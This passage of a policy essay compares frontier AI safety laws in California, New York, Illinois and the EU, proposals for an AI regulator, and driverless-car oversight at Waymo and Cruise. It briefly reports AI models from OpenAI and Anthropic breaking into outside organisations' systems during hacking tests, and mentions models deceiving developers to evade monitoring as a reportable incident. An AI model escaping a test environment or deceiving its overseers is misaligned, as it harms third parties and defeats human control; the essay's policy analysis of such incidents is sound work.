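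Responsible Care asked companies to analyse their risks and write plans, but it didn't specify a level of performance (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Fourteen American states made similar planning compulsory in the 1990s for factories that used toxic chemicals. These laws, a form of management-based regulation, made the factories review their production processes and set their own goals for reducing risk.

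*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 factories, some subject to these laws and others not, using the same federal register as the Responsible Care studies. Factories with a legal duty to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. A duty to plan therefore seems to have achieved what the chemical industry's voluntary codes did not, although both let companies choose their own targets. The comparison with those codes isn't exact, because Bennear studied manufacturing in general. States that pass such laws may also differ from others in ways that affect pollution.

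The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because factories report their releases only if they use more than a certain amount of a chemical. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year and a factory that uses 10,500 pounds releases 3,000 into the air. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, all its releases disappear from the register, though the air is hardly any cleaner. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project that included Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller (2004) estimate that such effects could account for up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law.

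Like Coglianese and Lazer, Stavins and Miller think compulsory planning suits industries where companies differ greatly and the risk is hard to measure. They add that it has an advantage when the size of the risk is uncertain and when a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules, both of which are true of frontier AI. However, when a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell afterwards whether the planning worked.

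### What worked, and how AI differs

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", people who understand the work well enough to judge it and don't answer to the company. The other studies mostly support this conclusion. Early Responsible Care had no outside checks. The FAA was independent of Boeing but didn't know enough about MCAS. INPO's inspectors knew reactors thoroughly, and a company that ignored them could face action from its insurer or the NRC. Penalties also matter, but they don't have to come from the inspector. Even good inspectors backed by strong penalties can miss problems, as they did with the corroded lid at Davis-Besse.

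A version of INPO for frontier AI would benefit from the small number of frontier developers, whose chief executives could all meet and would notice if one of them did no work. But INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities partly because most utilities served separate areas and didn't compete for customers. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn a rival's most valuable secrets. AI developers would probably need inspectors from outside the industry, who might know less. Such a body would also do nothing about deployers, which are too numerous for peer pressure among chief executives to work.

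It is less certain that a disaster at one AI developer would hurt the others. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, much as Three Mile Island threatened every reactor, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals. Congress could strengthen developers' shared interest in safety by making them help pay for the damage any one of them causes, as reactor owners must. Proposals to use the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI, such as the one by Kierans and colleagues, would therefore improve safety more if they copied the Act's shared payments as well as its cap on liability.

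AI also changes much faster than reactors or airliners. INPO can inspect a plant every two years because the plant will be much the same at the next visit. An inspector who examined an AI model in spring might find by summer that the company had replaced it, retrained it or connected it to new tools. Boeing's change to one system, MCAS, made that system more dangerous while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft, and AI developers make changes like that all the time. Inspectors would need continuous access, and developers would need a duty to report important changes as they happen.

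The most serious difference may be that AI safety is harder to measure. It has no unit like pounds of arsenic, and a developer that monitors its models less closely will count fewer incidents. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members only because a law had required factories to report their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, so developers could run a programme as weak as early Responsible Care for years before anyone could show that it wasn't working.

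## AI safety laws and what they leave to the firm

The first laws on frontier AI resemble the American planning laws for toxic chemicals. The AI laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leave most of its contents to the companies. Developers used to write these frameworks by choice and could drop them with few legal consequences.

California acted first with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics a framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects model weights.

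California's legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve an AI model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or evaded control. But the legislature didn't define how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. A developer that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance a year and one that accepts only 1 in a million would both comply if they followed their own frameworks. The legislature acknowledged this reliance on companies, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

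New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers sell the same models nationwide, so the three laws together amount to a "de facto national compliance standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

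The last column of the table describes only the duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act also covers many other uses of AI.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
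| Who sets the standard | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the Act and a code of practice |
| Who tests or checks | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus an auditor who checks compliance | Developer and outside experts; the European Commission can also evaluate models |
| Who hears of serious incidents | State emergency office, within 15 days | Financial regulator, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | The Commission's AI Office |
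| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | Only the developer | Only the developer | The Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But registration doesn't depend on whether the model is safe, and the penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

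### What legislators removed and restored

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill much stricter than the American laws that passed. According to Wharton's *SB 53*, it would have required outside audits, a way to shut a model down immediately and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training. A developer that had spent $500 million on that computing power could have owed $150 million.

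New York's bill was also tougher at first. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself had determined to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the final version contains no such ban. Losing the ban may matter less than it seems, because it depended on the developer's own determination. A company that wanted to release a model would have had a good reason not to make that determination, and Anthropic's old thresholds had the same weakness.

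Illinois has adopted both the 72-hour deadline and the audit that California gave up, and New York has adopted the deadline. None of the three states requires a way to shut a model down.

After the veto, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which government uses the industry's expertise but has independent ways to check its safety claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, since it requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't require it to use them.

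New York's law may end up more demanding than California's, even without an audit requirement. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The Act also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting and publication, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law.

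### Small fines and confidential reports

The fines are small for companies of this size. In August 2026, $1 million was about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A company that cared only about money would skip the $10 million precaution in the earlier example and pay the fine, even if it was certain to be caught, unless a court counted its failure as many separate violations.

A breach could still expose a developer to lawsuits. The three laws leave victims' existing rights to sue intact, and a jury would probably think a developer careless if it had ignored its own published safety plan. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The main effect may therefore be to make companies more cautious about what they claim. Their documents could become more honest but also vaguer, because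 precise promises are easier to break.

The laws also do not prevent a developer from weakening its framework. If Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could still have dropped it, provided it published the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The reporting duties are also narrow. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is mostly one that has already caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach under it, since the breach happened during a test and apparently injured nobody.

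The public won't see the reports that companies do file. All three states exempt these reports from freedom of information requests and will publish only anonymised totals, so nobody outside government will be able to compare AI developers the way King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

Employees can report what a company leaves out, but the new protections from retaliation in the California and Illinois laws cover only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on older, more general whistleblower law. Wharton reports that critics also thought SB 53 made protection too hard to qualify for, which could discourage people from speaking up.

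### What the Illinois auditor will check

From 2028 a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departure from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

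This goes well beyond early Responsible Care, but the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test for biological weapons risk with one short quiz. If it gives its model the quiz and acts on the result as promised, the auditor can report that the developer complied. The Act doesn't direct the auditor to judge whether the quiz was a good test.

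The independence rules also leave the developer some discretion. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The Act doesn't define a financial interest and expressly allows payment for services, so it might not bar a firm such as Accenture from auditing Anthropic, even though the two have a large contract.

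Illinois has also prepared for a weaker federal law. A developer can comply with the Act by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. Congress could still override the state law entirely, the outcome Brennan and colleagues fear.

### Which of OpenAI's promises are binding

OpenAI now has two overlapping safety documents. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, remains the company's own policy. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one that European rules require. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

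California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so OpenAI's promises in the second document have legal force there. The most important is that OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless added safeguards reduce it enough. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models, with some exceptions, and to reassess the whole framework at least once a year.

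These promises leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, and the top one for hacking closely matches the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable and, by "holistic judgment", whether a model has reached a tier. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and OpenAI is still working out how to assess a model's ability to manipulate people. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that OpenAI had missed a six-month review than that it had accepted too much risk.

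Outside testing is optional in the binding document, where OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from independent experts. The document's procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly, so OpenAI's document may be narrower than the law.

The slowdown of August 2026 shows why the division matters. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to restrict its internal work on Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework clearly prohibits deploying such a model without adequate safeguards but is much less definite about pausing its development. OpenAI's greatest sacrifice for safety therefore seems to have depended mainly on a promise it could withdraw. However, OpenAI couldn't lie about keeping that promise without legal risk, because California's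 ban on misleading statements covers a developer's management of catastrophic risk in general.

### Europe's first investigations

European law leaves companies less discretion. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

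In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. With a fine that large, the $10 million precaution would be worth taking even if the company thought it had only a 1% chance of being caught.

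The first test came almost at once, with break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had told the Commission about them privately before the news became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

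In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. In the four months since its powers began, the Commission has questioned the companies but hasn't fined either, so it's too early to tell whether the threat of a large fine makes developers more careful.

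### Whether the law stops at the laboratory door

The companies may have a good defence because the break-ins all happened during tests. The AI Act contains exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to a model that is still in testing.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, requires developers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. A developer that lets a hacking test reach the open internet may have failed in that duty before anything escaped. One of OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was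 already on the market when OpenAI disclosed the breach, which makes it harder to treat the whole episode as research on unreleased systems.

The official's interpretation would let the Commission punish an escape but give it little say over the precautions beforehand. This is close to how liability works, and like liability it would come too late if the first escape were a catastrophe. California has far less power over developers but requires more disclosure in one respect. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

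Anthropic's case also shows that an outside tester can create a danger as well as find one. Its models reached three organisations' systems because of a faulty set-up at Irregular, the company it had hired to help with the tests. KultureGeek reports that the attacks were fairly simple and relied on weak passwords and poorly protected services. A law that requires more outside testing therefore also needs to set security standards for the testers.

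### How Washington held back models without an AI law

Congress has passed no law comparable to SB 53 or the AI Act. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take AI regulation away from the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An order can direct federal agencies to challenge or discourage state laws, but it can't repeal them, and all three states' laws still stand.

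Yet in the summer of 2026 the federal government held back finished models, which no state can do under its AI law. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. OpenAI then had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials decided it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. Nolan writes that the administration did this "with few rules or transparency".

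These restrictions are the strongest evidence so far that a government can stop a frontier developer quickly when it wants to, but poor evidence that it can do so well. When no standard is published, a company can't build a model to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two rivals alike. Export controls also fit the problem badly because they deal with who receives a technology, not whether it is safe, and a model that escapes from a test in California hasn't been exported to anyone.

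Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the administration publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines), but that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

### Three proposals for a stronger regulator

In 2026 the leaders of three frontier developers each published a plan for government to do more. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release and rules that apply only to the most powerful systems, but they disagree about who should have the final say.

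In June, Amodei proposed a system of AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the results showed unacceptable risk. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protection against political favouritism, which the summer's improvised restrictions lacked.

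Amodei is less definite about who would do the testing. It could be a public agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. If developers could choose their own private testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient, so the government would need to assign testers itself or check their work closely. A public agency without enough engineers might end up delegating the work to the developers, as the FAA did with Boeing.

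Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers something like FINRA, the federally supervised body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, and the reviews could later become a condition of selling them. An industry-funded body could probably start sooner than a new government agency and pay the salaries that AI specialists expect. But American law requires nearly all stockbrokers to join FINRA, while Hassabis's body could not compel developers to take part during its voluntary stage. The studies of Responsible Care and of American clean-air promises suggest that it would then affect careless companies the least.

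Altman's plan is international and inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An American-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Of the three plans, only this one is built mainly around developers outside American jurisdiction, whom a domestic law does not cover. But its leverage depends on other countries needing American models, and would shrink as their own models improved. Model weights are also harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can count and seal, because anyone with a stolen copy of the weights can make another.

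Axios notes that critics of all three plans warn of regulatory capture. This concern seems most serious for Hassabis's plan, because the largest developers would presumably pay most of the budget. Even Amodei's plan would leave developers to design safeguards, secure their models and report incidents. The main change from SB 53 would be that someone other than the developer could reject the result.

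### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

One objection to the laws now in force is that they let private companies make decisions that belong to the public. When OpenAI decides what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, most of the people who would suffer if it was wrong have no say. Milton Friedman complained that executives who spend company money on social causes are in effect levying a tax without a vote. His complaint applies here too, and the possible harm is much greater than a lower dividend.

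The usual reply, that elected legislators chose this arrangement and can change it, is a fair answer to the claim that the companies have simply seized power. It is less convincing about the level of risk, since legislators never voted on one. It also doesn't apply to people in other countries, who can't vote in California.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a more precise way to judge such arrangements. One of its six tests, accountability, has three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the American system for medical devices as strong on this test because the regulator reviews evidence before a device is sold, discusses it in public committees and can withdraw a product. Rost alone made these ratings and presents them as hypotheses, but the test itself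 is useful.

SB 53 does moderately well on the first part, since developers must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. It does badly on the second, because developers don't need official approval for their frameworks and no official can order them to defend one. Ayres and Braithwaite's version of self-regulation included that kind of official review. On the third part, the state can impose penalties, but they are small and mostly apply when a company breaks rules it wrote itself.

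Legislators could fix part of this without becoming experts in AI. They could make the political decision about how much danger the public should accept and leave developers to work out how to make models safer. Aviation regulators already make such decisions. They expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which is often taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. A legislature could set a limit for AI and require developers to argue to an independent reviewer that they meet it. The reviewer couldn't measure such a small risk directly, so the argument would always be uncertain. Even so, companies would no longer set their own limit on risk.

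### How much regulators know

The opposite objection is that governments can't do more. Amodei gave this as a reason for starting with transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could easily have imposed useless work and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests.

Events in Europe in 2026 partly support the objection. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its own. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies' goodwill. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from both companies. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and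 GPT-6 Astra* reported that the agency had waited about a week for GPT-6 Astra and five months for Mythos. Five months is long enough for a developer to replace the model the agency asked to see.

Britain, by contrast, had the expertise. Its AI Security Institute published detailed tests of Mythos's hacking ability within six days, although it too relied on the developer's cooperation, as Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain observed in an article summarised by The EU AI Act Newsletter. So a government can build the necessary expertise, and a legal right of access isn't enough without it. The Commission's new powers have at least made it less dependent on developers' goodwill.

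Staffing is a harder problem. When the AI Office opened in 2024, the European Commission planned for about 100 people, most of them national experts and contract staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. They have many duties besides testing frontier models, including writing guidelines and codes of practice. The Commission has also sought contractors to help evaluate AI agents. New York and Illinois will make developers pay for their own supervision, which should help with salaries, though specialists may still prefer to work for a developer.

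This shortage is a good reason for officials not to write detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to let developers check themselves, because developers also have gaps in their knowledge. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests.

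## The safety record of driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars have a much longer record than most AI agents, which are too new for anyone to say how often they cause harm. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public without a driver since 2020, and since 2021 the US government has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. These records make it possible to check how well companies and regulators share responsibility for a system that acts by itself.

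### Who decides that a car is ready

In the United States, the company first decides whether its driverless cars are safe enough for public roads. Waymo tests each new version of its software against its own criteria and explains in a safety case why it considers the car safe enough. No federal agency has to approve the software beforehand. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner, even when it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer.

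States decide whether a company may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has unusually detailed rules, which it updated in April 2026. Before a company can apply to run a commercial service, it must test with a safety driver and then without one, driving 50,000 miles in each phase if it uses ordinary cars. It must also prepare a safety case and report its mileage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that Waymo also needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to expand to San Diego.

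The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports and oversees recalls, which for these cars are usually software updates. It can open investigations, but companies often declare recalls themselves. When Waymo did so in June 2026, NHTSA (2026) replied with a letter acknowledging the recall and asking the company to check the details.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

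Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had about 180 crashes in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
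|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The result depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build in four steps:

1. They take police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Freeways are excluded.
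2. They count the vehicles that crashed and divide by the miles that people drove. If two cars collide, that counts as two crashed vehicles, because Waymo's own rate counts each of its cars.
3. They raise the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Most of the fall in injury crashes does not depend on the third step. Without it, the fall would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and also shows a fall of 82%.

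Waymo's staff published the method in peer-reviewed journals, using data from 7.1 million miles of driving and later 56.7 million. Anyone can download the data behind the latest figures and repeat the calculation. But the company can't adjust for the time of day, and the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but not that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

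### What outside studies add

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Because companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that this was true of only 22% of the crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

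Those judgements were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo. But an error in the mileage would overturn the result only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported.

The two analyses differ most on Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a rate of police-reportable crashes there 4% higher than that of human drivers, but from a small sample. They also differ widely on San Francisco, where IIHS reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses count different crashes over different years, but the San Francisco gap probably also reflects which human drivers they used for comparison. IIHS used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove roughly within the city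 itself. Waymo gives more weight to drivers in the areas its cars use, and dense areas tend to have more crashes. The evidence that Waymo has a safety advantage is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

Empty cars also make driverless cars look safer in the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. In crashes of comparable seriousness, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They are less likely to explain all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

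Nobody can yet reliably compare the fatal crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers, because at the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles of surface-street driving.

The results also apply only to Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders generally can't calculate their crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, but it covered only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles.

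Crash counts that don't account for miles driven can overstate the danger of driverless cars. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but its crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car didn't detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

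Cruise had video of the dragging. The morning after the crash, its employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference but left out the dragging. They tried to play the video, but technical problems kept the part showing the dragging from playing. That afternoon, the company filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. It gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but didn't correct the report then or in another report ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes these events in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

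NHTSA therefore had both a false report and the evidence that contradicted it within a day. California's DMV, however, learned of the dragging from another government agency and then had to ask Cruise for the footage, according to the order it issued later that month. The order suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver.

The fines came afterwards and were small. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, as KSFO reported, and in November 2024 the company agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false record. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driving its cars, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business.

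Most gaps in crash reports are probably less sinister, but they are common. Jang found 112 reports in which the company had ticked the box for airbag deployment. In at least 20 of them, the company's written account didn't mention the airbag. A regulator that relied on the written accounts would miss some of the more serious crashes.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began driving on California's freeways without a driver in November 2025. The following spring, its cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones in Arizona and California. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between the cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to the recall report quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

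Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after finding that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company returned to freeways in July.

The repairs didn't fully work. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban became public six days later.

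Waymo also suspended freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars can still use surface streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show the department its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to California's freeways. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. It had no remedy yet for the one covering closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

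Waymo acted within a day in May, faster than any regulator could have, but it also decided for itself, wrongly, that the problem was fixed. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. In both cases Waymo was well placed to spot the fault but not to judge whether its own repair had worked.

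The ban is compatible with the good crash record because the DMV acted on near misses. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the company says nobody crashed or was hurt in the construction zones, so the entries wouldn't have raised its crash rate. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" (quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). He expects the ban to hurt Waymo's airport business in particular, so the company has a strong commercial reason to satisfy the DMV.

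### A named company in Britain

American law partly leaves courts to decide who is responsible for a driverless car's mistakes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of this in advance. A car needs government authorisation as self-driving, which it can get only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or watching it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, the government can fine that company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

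Under the Act, a person in the car who could take over driving is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still take over if the car alerts them to do so and gives them enough time, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

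The Act also deals with what Cruise did. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have provided, and a more serious offence applies if someone is then killed or badly hurt. The Act's safety standard is also stricter than Waymo's benchmark, because authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and a car could be safer than the average driver without meeting that standard.

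Britain has little experience of the system. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full Act working in the second half of 2027, and it brought forward permits for small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. It still had to write the detailed safety principles for judging each car, and began gathering evidence for them in 2025. There is no evidence yet on whether naming a responsible company makes cars safer.

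### What carries over to other AI systems

Comparing the safety of driverless cars and human drivers requires counts of harms and miles driven for both. A hospital could compare its AI booking agent with its clerks in the same way, by recording every booking and every mistake. If the clerks make one mistake in every 200 appointments, they would make about 50 in 10,000. An agent that made only 25 in 10,000 would almost certainly be better, and a busy hospital could find this out within months.

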